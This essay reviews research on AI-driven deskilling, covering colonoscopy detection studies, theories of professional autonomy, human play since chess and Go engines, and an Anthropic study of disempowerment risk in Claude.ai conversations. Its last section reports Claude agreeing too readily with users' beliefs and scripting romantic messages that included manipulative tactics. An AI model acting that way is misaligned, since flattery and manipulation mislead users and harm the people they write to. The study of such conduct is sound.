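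*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) examines how doctors perform after they lose access to AI. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma. The table shows their results beside the Polish ones. The two studies used different measures, so only the changes along each row are worth comparing.

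| Doctors | Before AI | With AI on | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (on days without AI) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after removal) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after removal) |

Only the less experienced doctors found more with AI, and neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The less experienced group's rate looks higher in the last phase largely because the three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did 299 of the group's 678 colonoscopies in the first phase but only 56 of 476 in the last. Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, almost no gain remained. Among the experienced doctors, three had a higher rate in the last phase than in the first and three had a lower one, about what one would expect if AI had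 no lasting effect.

Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so AI might have a harmful effect that wears off after doctors stop using it. That fits the idea of a lapse in attention. But the Norwegian study doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval runs from roughly 23%, which would be a fall nearly as bad as the Polish one, to roughly 31%, which would be a rise.

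Other evidence is more limited. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years of AI use, and an editorial in the journal Endoscopy, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result "a reassuring signal". However, the doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time, which could hide a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but they assessed only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

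The best next step would be a larger trial that randomly assigns doctors to work with or without AI and tests both groups unaided, once during the period of AI use and again some months after it ends.

### What counts as a competent doctor

People's idea of a good endoscopist (a doctor who performs such examinations) would change only if training and certification started counting what doctors achieve with the software on. A fall in unaided detection would not change it by itself.

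In its official position paper, written by Mori and colleagues, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy still puts unaided skill first. The society's panel voted on a statement that doctors who use AI need basic competence in standard procedures, and 93% supported it. The society also says that doctors should learn not to rely on AI alone, and that hospitals should monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce it. It suggests that hospitals may need a "washout period" without AI to see how AI has affected their doctors, and may consider withdrawing the software if it does harm. These statements rest on expert opinion because the panel found no prospective studies. The panel made no recommendation on whether trainees should have AI from their first day or only after learning the basics.

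So the formal standard has not changed, at least in this society's guidance, but it could still change in practice. Suppose a hospital expects a detection rate of 25%, and one of its doctors reaches 22% alone and 30% with AI. If the hospital calculates her rate from all her recent work, and the software is always on, she passes. The hospital then isn't checking her unaided skill, even though nobody has decided that it no longer matters. According to Budzyń and colleagues, about a quarter of endoscopists in a large trial fell short of the recommended rate, so hospitals have a reason to welcome rates that include AI-assisted work.

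Counting aided performance can be reasonable, because if every patient is examined with AI, the aided rate is what patients can expect. A hospital could publish that rate and track its doctors' unaided rate separately. The World Endoscopy Organization (2025), in *The legal and ethical framework for AI in gastrointestinal endoscopy*, expects AI to bring new performance indicators and wants professional societies to settle how these affect legal liability. Liability could matter more than any curriculum, since doctors will focus on whichever rate a court would ask about.

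### Competence and values within a field

A doctor can lose some control over her medical decisions without losing control over the rest of her life. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) use the term "domain-specific autonomy" for self-government within one field of skill, such as medicine. They divide it into competence and authenticity, and argue that decision support can harm both.

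Competence suffers first because AI gives few signs that it is failing. When a patient breathes during an MRI scan, the radiologist notices and knows that the image will be poor. But an AI system can report just as much confidence when an image is unlike any in its training data, so the user sees nothing unusual. Buijsman and colleagues connect this with metacognition, people's ability to monitor their own thinking. A skilled person feels doubt at roughly the right moments and slows down. Without a warning sign, she doesn't slow down, so she may follow bad advice or, if she has learned to distrust the system altogether, ignore good advice. This can happen on her first day with the software, while her skills are still intact.

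Over the years, a doctor may also lose her skills. Buijsman and colleagues cite auditors who had mostly worked with support software and did worse at audit tasks than colleagues with similar experience, and finance professionals who said they knew less about their customers as they relied more on AI. Buijsman and colleagues distinguish between losing the knowledge needed for a decision and losing confidence in one's ability to make it. Each loss makes the other worse. A doctor who has lost some knowledge is right to overrule the software less often than before, but one who has lost only confidence will let its mistakes stand even when she spots them.

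Their argument about authenticity starts from the condition that a person should at least be able to notice if her values change, because otherwise she can't judge whether the change suits her. In an experiment they cite, a biased chatbot swayed people's opinions as they wrote. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the bias noticed it, and 30% of those who didn't. In another experiment, people classified medical images with a biased AI and kept making the same kind of mistake when they no longer had its help.

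The second experiment shows that people can adopt errors, which is not the same as adopting new values. Neither experiment shows that a professional came to care about different things in her work. A clear case in colonoscopy would be a doctor who used to take pride in a thorough search and now feels she has done her job once she has dealt with every box on the screen. The Polish and Norwegian researchers measured what doctors found, not what they cared about, so their results don't show whether this happens.

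Buijsman and colleagues regard such a change in values as more serious than a lost skill. A skill may return once the software is gone, as the Norwegian results might suggest, but someone whose values have shifted would have to judge the shift by her new values.

They want designers to change the whole setting in which people use AI, not only the algorithm. Software could warn a doctor when an image differs greatly from those it was trained on. It could also point out facts that undermine its advice. For example, NarxCare, an American system that estimates whether a patient is addicted to opioids, may count painkillers that the patient bought for a pet, so highlighting prescriptions from vets would help. To protect values, they propose systems that adapt to different users' values, and "positive friction", which means small, deliberate interruptions that make people stop and think.

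Their main proposal is to stop giving people the job of correcting a machine. Mistakes are hard to spot and attention wanders, particularly if the machine is usually right. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, AI replaced one of the two radiologists who normally read each scan. The remaining radiologist worked independently, and either the radiologist or the AI could flag a scan for follow-up. Screening became more sensitive and took less work, and the radiologist kept practising the whole task. The worst arrangement punishes doctors for disagreeing with the machine. Those who prescribe more opioids than NarxCare advises may be labelled overprescribers and risk their licences. A law requiring human oversight won't help much if the people overseeing the machine are afraid to overrule it.

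Colonoscopy is a difficult case for this proposal because the software analyzes only what the doctor's camera shows, and she sees the boxes it draws around possible growths as she works. Designers could perhaps delay each box until she has had a chance to find the growth herself, but she would then have to go back for the ones she missed.

Buijsman and colleagues recommend that people who have to share a task with AI regularly do it alone, as pilots must. The Polish doctors already worked without AI on many days, but their unaided detection still fell. If AI caused the fall, practice days are not enough, and doctors may also need feedback on what they missed.

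### Why skills need other people

*AI deskilling is a structural problem* (Ferdman, 2025, *AI & Society*) argues that the abilities people develop depend largely on what their environment encourages them to do, as a library encourages reading. On this view, telling doctors to look harder and not get lazy asks them to resist their surroundings by willpower alone.

Ferdman starts from the Aristotelian idea that people flourish by developing and using their core capacities to think and judge well, care for others, create, and persist when something is hard. On this account, using these capacities well is valuable in itself. Someone who climbs Mount Everest has achieved something that a person who reaches the summit by helicopter has not, even though both enjoy the same view.

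People acquire such capacities the way they acquire skills, through what Ferdman calls habituation. This is slow practice on many different cases, with mistakes and disappointments, and it gives people control over their own actions. A skilled person starts the activity herself and adjusts it as she goes, whereas a habit is only a response to a trigger. This distinction fits colonoscopy software well. A doctor who waits for the software to draw a box is responding to a trigger rather than directing her own attention as she searches the bowel wall, even if she would find the same adenoma either way.

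Habituation also requires other people. A mentor passes on the technique and, by working alongside the novice, a sense that it is worth having. Ferdman calls this "shared valuing", and it explains how a loss of skill could lead to redefinition. People who learn a skill only superficially never find out what mastery is like, so they have little reason to want it or to teach it. Once enough people are in that position, the skill loses status. Ferdman calls surroundings that interfere with this kind of learning "capacity-hostile environments".

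A hospital could find out whether it has become one by recording how often senior doctors let trainees search without AI, how long they spend discussing what a trainee overlooked, and whether each new group of trainees thinks unaided searching is worth learning. If, after ten years with AI, trainees value it as much as their teachers do, Ferdman's spiral has not begun there. The early signs from training are not bad. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, and as a group they did no worse afterwards.

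Ferdman cites the Polish study among the evidence that AI weakens human abilities, but her own distinction between skills and core capacities makes it a doubtful example. She accepts that people can lose skills such as hunting, basket-weaving or coding without harm, but worries about losing the capacities that make a good life possible. Spotting polyps on a screen looks more like a skill than a core capacity. It may help train patience and attention, which matter elsewhere, but that would need separate evidence. A reader who doesn't share Ferdman's view of the good life can also reject the claim that using a capacity is valuable apart from its results. Losing the capacity would then matter only because of the practical harm it causes.

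### Do patients need skilled doctors?

A patient with an adenoma wants it found, and it doesn't matter to him whether the doctor would have found it without help. He shouldn't have to risk cancer so that the doctor can develop her abilities.

Whether patients gain depends on how much the software adds and how often it is on. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that AI did cause the whole Polish fall, from 28.4% to 22.4%. The overall detection rate would then be

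overall rate = 22.4% + share of colonoscopies with AI × percentage points that AI adds.

If AI adds 8.1 points, as in the pooled trials, hospitals would have to use it in 74% of colonoscopies to get back to the old rate. If they used it in all of them, the rate would be 30.5%, a gain of 2.1 points over the old rate instead of 8.1. If AI adds only the 2.9 points seen in Poland, patients would be worse off than before even if hospitals always used it. The objection is therefore strongest for a tool that helps a lot and is always used.

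It also treats detection as the goal, when patients need to avoid getting cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a recent commentary, warns that researchers don't yet know whether the extra detection reduces cancers and deaths. Some critics think the additional polyps AI finds are mostly tiny ones that would probably never have become dangerous. In another example of Goodhart's law, removing those polyps raises the detection rate but does little for patients.

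For now, good detection also requires a capable doctor, because the software can't mark a growth behind a fold that she hasn't opened out. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, doctors with low detection rates gained almost nothing from AI (19.3% without it, 20% with it), while those with high rates went from 39.2% to 45.8%. Each group had only two doctors, and even the larger gain could be due to chance, but it is plausible that AI helps more when the doctor exposes more of the colon. Someone also has to notice if an update makes the software worse. If nobody in the department could, the hospital would have reached what Yao calls capacity dissolution, where colonoscopies continue but no one can tell whether they are any good.

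All these replies defend skill as a means to detection, so they get weaker as the software gets better. Buijsman and colleagues would probably accept that. They see no harm in people forgetting mental arithmetic, because calculators rarely fail and their serious failures are easy to spot, and they would presumably say the same of an equally dependable detector. Ferdman would still have reason to object, but only if searching for polyps exercises a core capacity. Her argument is stronger for other parts of the job, such as deciding whether a frail 85-year-old should have a colonoscopy at all. The studies of detection rates did not test that kind of judgement.

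Keeping doctors in practice by switching off the AI also means missing some adenomas. If AI raises the share of patients in whom doctors find an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points, and a hospital switches it off one day in ten, doctors will miss adenomas in about 8 more patients out of every 1,000. Doctors could instead practise on recorded examinations with the AI's boxes hidden, then compare their findings with an expert's. This would show them what they had overlooked without putting patients at risk, although a recording can't teach them to steer the camera.

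## Chess and Go players measured against engines

A doctor's adenoma detection rate is a fairly good proxy for her skill, but it can take years to learn whether her patients stayed healthy. A game of chess ends within hours in a win, a loss or a draw, and both players accept the result. Programs called engines also play so much better than people that they can judge every move. If a measure this close to the goal still changes what people value in a player, better measurement won't be enough to prevent such changes elsewhere.

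### How a chess engine scores a move

An engine searches through possible moves and replies and evaluates the resulting positions, assuming that both sides will choose the best moves it can find. It scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +100 is an advantage worth about one pawn. A move's centipawn loss is how far its score falls below that of the engine's first choice. ChessBio's glossary entry *Accuracy in chess* lists the average centipawn loss over a game as one common measure of how well someone played.

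A centipawn matters more in some positions than in others. A player who throws away 300 centipawns in a level position has made a serious mistake, but if she was already winning easily, it hardly matters. The chess website Lichess therefore converts centipawns into winning chances, based on games between strong human players, and then converts the drop in winning chances into an accuracy percentage. It publishes both formulas:

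Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

Accuracy% = 103.1668 × e^(−0.04354 × (Win% before − Win% after)) − 3.1669

Suppose a player's move lowers her evaluation from +100 to 0 centipawns. At +100, the first formula gives 50 + 50 × (2 ÷ 1.692 − 1), or 59.1%. At 0 it gives 50%, so the move lost her 9.1 percentage points. The second formula then gives an accuracy of 103.1668 × 0.673 − 3.1669, or about 66%. The table compares her move with two others that also lose 100 centipawns.

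| Value before and after | Winning chances before | Winning chances after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +100 to 0 | 59.1% | 50.0% | 66% |
| +600 to +500 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 84% |
| +1000 to +900 | 97.5% | 96.5% | 95% |

The value of an advantage also depends on who is playing. The forum post *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* cites the documentation of Stockfish, the engine behind Lichess's analysis, in which +100 means a 50% chance of winning and almost as high a chance of a draw. If a draw counts as half a win, the expected score is nearly 75%, compared with 59% on Lichess. The difference is probably because people often lose advantages that engines would usually keep.

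To score a whole game, Lichess gives more weight to moves in turbulent stretches and lets a few terrible moves lower the score sharply. It also tuned the calculation to match how players expect accuracy to feel. According to chessenginelab's *Comparing Different Ways to Calculate Accuracy*, accuracy has become the most popular measure of how well people play.

### What accuracy leaves out

Lichess points out that, in an engine's evaluation, a player can never improve her winning chances by moving. The best move only preserves the advantage she already had. A brilliant sacrifice and an obvious recapture can therefore both score 100%, because the engine measures whether a move is sound but not how hard it is to find. A player can also score highly because her opponent blundered early or kept playing a lost position in which few of her moves could hurt her chances. A stronger player who steers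 the game into complications may score lower, since both sides make more mistakes there.

Complications can be a good choice against a human opponent. Suppose the position is level, and a player can either make a safe move that keeps her winning chances at 50% or set a trap. If her opponent finds the one good reply, she drops to −100 centipawns, which gives her a 41% chance. If he misses it, her chances rise to 70%. When one opponent in four would find the reply, the trap gives her

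0.25 × 41% + 0.75 × 70% ≈ 63%.

The trap is the better choice unless more than about 69% of opponents would find the reply. But because the engine evaluates each move against the best reply, the trap gets an accuracy of only 66%, while the safe move gets 100%. Lantz makes the same point about poker in *go lives*, arguing that someone who plays perfectly against a drunk tourist is playing badly, because she could win more money by exploiting his mistakes.

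Accuracy also doesn't measure courage, style or beauty. This does little harm as long as tournaments reward only results. If a chess school admitted pupils by their accuracy, applicants would have a reason to choose simple positions and weak opponents, and Goodhart's law would apply to accuracy as it does to essay length.

### Engines that predict human moves

Researchers can model some aspects of human play that accuracy doesn't measure. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduces Maia, a chess engine built to make the moves a person would make. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* describes Maia as a customised version of AlphaZero that was trained on human games, whereas the original AlphaZero taught itself chess. The researchers can set Maia to a particular skill level, and it predicts human moves better than ordinary engines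 do. They also used their methods to predict when a player is about to make a serious mistake.

A model like this could estimate how hard a move is. If it predicts that 2% of players at a given level would find one move and 90% would find another, a website could give more credit for the first. The model could also estimate how many opponents would fall into a trap. Style is partly measurable too. *Maia-2* (2024), which presents a successor to Maia, cites research on detecting a player's style from her decisions and on modelling individual players.

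Beauty is harder to measure, as one famous move in Go shows. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Almost all commentators agreed that no human would have played its 37th move in the second game. Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the engineers put the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee said the move convinced him that AlphaGo was creative. The engineers' number measures how unusual the move was, but it can't explain why Lee admired it, because most moves that people would almost never play are bad.

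### Professional Go since AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied what happened to professional play afterwards. They collected more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo, a superhuman Go program that anyone can download, then simulated 10,000 continuations for every decision. The researchers defined the quality of a move as

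100 − (win rate of KataGo's best move − win rate of the player's move).

If KataGo's move would give a 55% chance of winning and the player's move 52%, the player's move scores 97, which is 100 minus the difference. To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before, and subtracted its move number from 60. A game that became new at move 8 scores 52, and one that became new at move 20 scores 40.

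The quality of Go players' decisions hardly improved in the 66 years before AlphaGo, then rose sharply. Their moves also became more novel. Before superhuman programs, new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, which almost closed the gap. These differences are small for a single move, but they can add up over the 30 moves each player makes in the first 60.

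Players could have improved by memorising the program's moves, so Shin and colleagues tested that explanation. About 40% of the moves matched KataGo's choice, but the quality of the other 60% also rose. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game is new and memory is of little use. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred moves. Memorising probably helped, but it can't explain the whole improvement.

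The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, but a coincidence seems unlikely after 66 nearly flat years. Its measure shares a weakness with chess accuracy. KataGo values a position as if superhuman players will finish the game, so a professional who got better at setting traps for people would receive no credit. Still, Lee's own assessment supports the main finding. At a forum that Jang (2026) covered in *The More You Use AI, the More New "Human Moves" Appear*, he said the gap in strength between himself and Shin Jin-seo, today's top player, was like that between heaven and earth. He said Go had shown that people improve quickly when they understand AI and learn from it.

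The way players use engines may explain why these results differ so much from the fall in unaided detection among the Polish doctors. The doctors had the software on while they treated patients. Go professionals study with an engine and then compete without it, so every match tests what they can do alone.

### Whether openings have become more alike

In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) counted how often professional Go players used each standard corner pattern in games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one corner. Masters had refined these patterns over centuries, but the old favourites quickly fell out of use after the first strong public program appeared in February 2017. A pattern that had almost never occurred before became the most popular and soon made up 18.7% of the total.

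The new patterns were better balanced between the two players, but less varied. The four most common patterns made up 8% to 13% of play for 15 years, then as much as 37%. Choi and colleagues also used a measure equal to the chance that two patterns picked at random are the same. It rose from about 0.5% to 5%, as if players had gone from choosing evenly among 200 patterns to choosing evenly among 20.

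This is compatible with the increase in novelty because the two studies measured different things. Shin and colleagues compared sequences of moves across the whole board. Four patterns can fill four corners in 256 ways (4⁴, counting mirror images separately), and players can interrupt play in one corner to start another. Games can therefore diverge from previous games at an earlier move even as their corners become more alike.

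Go openings had also lost variety before AI. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined the first two moves of 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024. The diversity of these moves was lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory, and rose moderately when the programs arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace of change has since returned to its earlier level. Two moves can't show how a corner fight develops, so this result doesn't contradict the finding about patterns, but it does suggest that AI disturbed some parts of the opening much less than others.

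A respected player can also make play more uniform. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised a move that had been gaining popularity and had a decent win rate. Beheim reports that it vanished from professional play shortly afterwards.

Some players find it depressing that openings have become so uniform. Ke Jie, a former world number one, said in 2021 that endlessly repeated openings were tiring and painful to watch, according to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026), a repost of an MIT Technology Review article. Many players say that the first 50 moves of a game often match AI suggestions. But Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages, which they can't prepare for. The interesting decisions may have moved to the middle of the game because openings became uniform.

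### Learning moves without reasons

Engine moves rarely come with explanations. Nam Chi-hyung, a Go professor at Myongji University, says top players haven't yet worked out the general principles behind them. In the forum thread *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, Graham quotes her and a player who describes learning from AI as developing a gut feeling, both from the same magazine article. If that player is typical, training with AI has made players rely more on intuition, the quality that job applicants hide from an AI assessor.

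The players have evidently learned something, since they also make better moves in positions they haven't memorised. But a player who can't say why a move is good will struggle to teach it, and won't easily notice when it stops being good. The form of the feedback can help. Nate Morse, a Go teacher, told Lantz that earlier programs gave only a win rate, while KataGo also estimates the margin in points, which is how people judge a game. This immediately made KataGo more useful for study. Graham's thread also mentions 2024 work in which DeepMind researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters through puzzles.

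In 2026, Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, and won two. In the second game he played a long, complicated corner sequence perfectly because he had memorised KataGo's answers. Morse, a Go teacher, thinks Shin also calculated better than the program in all three games, but was worse at judging which of several promising positions was best. This is only one person's opinion, but it reverses the common view that people are better than machines at judgment and worse at calculation.

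It is less clear who gains most. Choi and colleagues found that the best players adopted the new patterns more fully. In 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those used by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those used by the bottom tenth. The researchers infer that learning from a program that gives no reasons takes great skill. This is plausible, but adopting a pattern doesn't necessarily make someone play better. The researchers also cite studies that tend to find larger gains for the less skilled, including their own *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?* (2025).

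Players and commentators also disagree about whether AI has widened the gap between top players and the rest. Lee says it has, because top players use AI better (Seoul Shinmun, *Lee Sedol on the Tenth Anniversary of the AlphaGo Match*, 2026). The article in Graham's thread says AI has narrowed the gap by helping everyone perfect their openings, and has greatly improved training for women, who had long been underdogs. Both could be right about different stages of the game. Anyone can now study openings with an engine stronger than any master, but the middle game still depends on what players can work out for themselves.

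### What players admire

Korean players traditionally called the highest professional rank *ip shin*, "the one who entered the realm of gods", as Go Magic's *The Twilight of the Gods* explains. Lee, who held that rank, now says in Kim's *AI's Go Is at a Divine Level* (2026) that AI play since 2020 is close to divine and that he can't bring himself to question its moves.

He retired in 2019. In an interview, *A Go Life Shaken by AlphaGo* (Yeon, 2026), he says he learned Go as an art, which should have no right answer, and that players now study from what amounts to an answer sheet. In the MIT Technology Review article, he complains that "Go has become a mind sport". He had hoped to advance the game and inspire others by showing them new directions. Once he had to follow AI, he felt his work as a professional had lost its meaning. AI had changed the standing of what he was proudest of, but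 it hadn't taken away any of his ability, so this isn't deskilling.

A better guide to winning has changed what Go means, which is odd because winning was always the aim. One explanation is that players' ignorance had left room for taste. When nobody knew which of two openings was stronger, a professional could choose the one she found beautiful without knowingly hurting her chances. Now she can use KataGo to see that it lowers her chances of winning by, say, two percentage points. The drop may be smaller against a human opponent, who may not know how to exploit her choice, but she can no longer treat it as purely a matter of style.

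Lee's most admired move shows that a move could already win a game without reflecting what the player valued in it. He won the fourth game against AlphaGo with a move that people still call divine. He told the audience at the event Kim covered that he would never have played it against a human. He played it only to make the program malfunction, knowing that it went against his philosophy of the game, and he says he has never done such a thing before or since.

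Other players have adapted without giving up. Shin Jin-seo used to have a fighting style and tried to play more like AI, but he warns players not to abandon their own style, according to Asia Today's *Ten Years of AlphaGo*. If he means that, he is using the engine's evaluation for his own ends, which is not value capture. Lee has also become more hopeful. He told The Korea Herald, in *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it*, that human moves carry personality and emotion that AI moves lack, and that the human game can continue.

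### Why few personal decisions resemble a game

The improvement in Go depended on conditions that are rare outside games. As Dean notes, Go has deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, for winning or losing. Both players accept winning as the goal before they start. A program can therefore play out thousands of continuations from any position and compare them, and a professional can learn within seconds how much a move reduced her chance of winning. If she doubts the program, she can play the position out against it, and she can try again in the next game.

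A program could give a woman a score out of 100 for taking a job abroad, but she would have no way to test it as a Go player tests KataGo. She may care about her career, her marriage and her ageing parents, and no rule fixes how much each should count. It may take ten years to find out how the move turned out, and she will never see the life she would have had at home. Living abroad may also change what she wants, so that she judges the decision by values she didn't hold when she made it.

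Parts of her decision do resemble a game. Software can calculate her income after tax or compare the cost of flats, and she can soon check whether it was right. Choi and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply even to fields such as healthcare and finance, where the skills are broader and less structured than in Go. A personal decision also requires choosing what to aim for. When Lee retired, an engine could have shown him how to win more games, but he had to decide for himself whether winning was still worth his time.

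## Chatbot advice on relationships and other personal matters

Many people now discuss decisions like a move abroad with a chatbot. Unlike a Go engine or a call counter, a chatbot doesn't have to reduce the decision to a number. If the woman with the job offer writes that she would feel guilty about leaving her parents, the chatbot can discuss that guilt and anything else she puts into words, even if no metric captures it.

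But the chatbot can't take into account anything about her that she hasn't told it, such as how lonely she was the last time she moved, which her sister remembers. Its answers may also limit which questions she considers. If she asks how to break the news to her husband and gets three good drafts, she may send one without asking herself whether she wants to go. The threat to her autonomy therefore depends less on a narrow standard of ability than on how much of the judgment she hands over and whether the result still reflects her own values.

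In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the website of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is about whole societies rather than single conversations.

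### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about the world are false, her value judgements aren't true to her values, or her actions don't fit those values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or press her, without her noticing, into putting the economy above the environment. Or she might know what she thinks but be short of time, and submit a chatbot-written public comment that misstates her position.

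In the last case, she could still have written the comment herself. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to a person, not by her abilities. They don't count forgetting how to navigate by the stars as disempowering if GPS does the job, and they don't object to deference as such. Their study is therefore relevant to deference and authenticity, but it can't show that anyone has lost an ability.

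A transcript rarely reveals what somebody truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare it to a visit to the doctor. The doctor controls the prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands her illness, which gives him power over her whether or not he misuses it. They rated three kinds of potential:

- Distorted beliefs: the chatbot could lead the user to believe something false, for example by agreeing that her neighbour is spying on her through the television.
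- Delegated value judgements: the user leaves it to the chatbot to decide what is right, or whether somebody is a good person.
- Outsourced action: the user hands over decisions or messages that involve her values.

To protect privacy, no researcher read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical work, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then followed written rules to rate each one as none, mild, moderate or severe. Under the rules for outsourced action, having a chatbot write a science paper doesn't count, because the topic doesn't involve the student's values, but having it write an ethics paper is mild. Asking across a dozen messages whether to text someone, what to say and how long to wait before replying is moderate. Having the chatbot write a dating profile and then the messages to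 everyone who answers it is severe.

The rules also cover the reasons a chatbot gives. A chatbot that recommends a job because the user has said she wants stability is applying her values. But if it recommends the job for its higher pay, and she never said that pay came first, then under the rules it is making a value judgement for her. She may not notice that the chatbot has settled the question this way, because higher pay sounds like a plain fact in the job's favour.

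To check Opus's ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, covering the three measures and four risk factors such as the user's vulnerability. Opus gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a rater who answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

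A check on 50 conversations also can't show whether estimates of very rare events are right. If Opus wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, the estimated rate would be 0.05% even if none were actually severe. The screening reduces this risk by removing most ordinary conversations, but in a separate test it also removed about 12% of those rated moderate or severe.

### How common the problems were

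The table shows how often Opus gave a severe rating, how many conversations the researchers summarised from those rated moderate or severe, and how often conversations contained signs that the harm had happened, such as regret or action based on a false belief.

| Measure | Severe | Moderate or severe, summarised | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 7,200 | 0.048% |
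| Delegated value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 7,883 | None found |
| Outsourced action | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 13,172 | 0.018% |

Severe cases were rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential for distorted beliefs. The most common problem was that Claude agreed too readily with what users already believed, particularly about what other people thought or felt. It rarely invented facts.

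Personal subjects had much higher rates. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating on at least one measure, as did about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. In software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations, the share was below 1%. The low average across all conversations therefore understates how often Claude's conversations about relationships received these ratings.

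About 720 conversations showed signs of actual harm from distorted beliefs, and about 270 from outsourced action. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds, because someone who regrets following advice may never go back to tell the chatbot. But they tested the classifiers for actual harm on only a handful of examples, so the figures could also be too high. They found no changed value judgements, but they could have missed some, since a person whose values have shifted may not notice.

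### Messages sent word for word

Complete scripts were the most common form of outsourced action, and personal relationships were the most common subject. Information about them comes from a language model's summaries of groups of similar conversations. The summaries' quotations are illustrative, not exact, and the researchers noticed that the summaries weren't always faithful to the transcripts.

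In one group, users asked Claude for romantic messages across 50 to more than 100 exchanges. Claude gave them exact wording, emojis and timing, such as waiting three or four hours before replying. It also estimated their chances and suggested manipulative tactics. Users sent the messages with few or no changes, then came back to ask what to say next.

In another group of about 50 cases, users sent someone they were dating, a relative or a former partner messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Users often regretted it at once, and some recipients rejected or blocked them. According to the summary, users wrote "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

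These complaints are the study's best evidence of lost authenticity, because the users object that the words weren't theirs, and not only that the messages failed. But people also regret messages they wrote themselves, and someone whose message has just ended a relationship has a reason to disown it. Users whose scripts worked had less reason to complain, even if the words were just as unlike them. Researchers could separate lost authenticity from regret over the outcome by asking people, before any reply arrives, how well a message expresses what they wanted to say. They could then compare the answers for chatbot scripts, drafts from a friend and messages people wrote alone.

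The summary of the romantic scripts also states that users didn't develop their own ability to communicate. The study can't establish this, because it examined each conversation separately and didn't test how well these users wrote without Claude. Some may have asked for help because they had communicated poorly for years.

### Rising rates and satisfied users

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers looked for trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe rating rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

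The growing use of Claude for personal matters can't fully explain the rise, because the rates also rose within personal subjects. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took several months, and a change caused by the new models alone should have been more sudden. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

The rise may also reflect a change in who left ratings. Suppose 1,000 users each rate a conversation in one month, including 500 who are complaining about faulty code and 50 whose conversations the study would flag. If better models later halve the complaints, only 750 ratings remain, and the flagged share rises from 5% to 6.7% even though the number of flagged conversations is still 50. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

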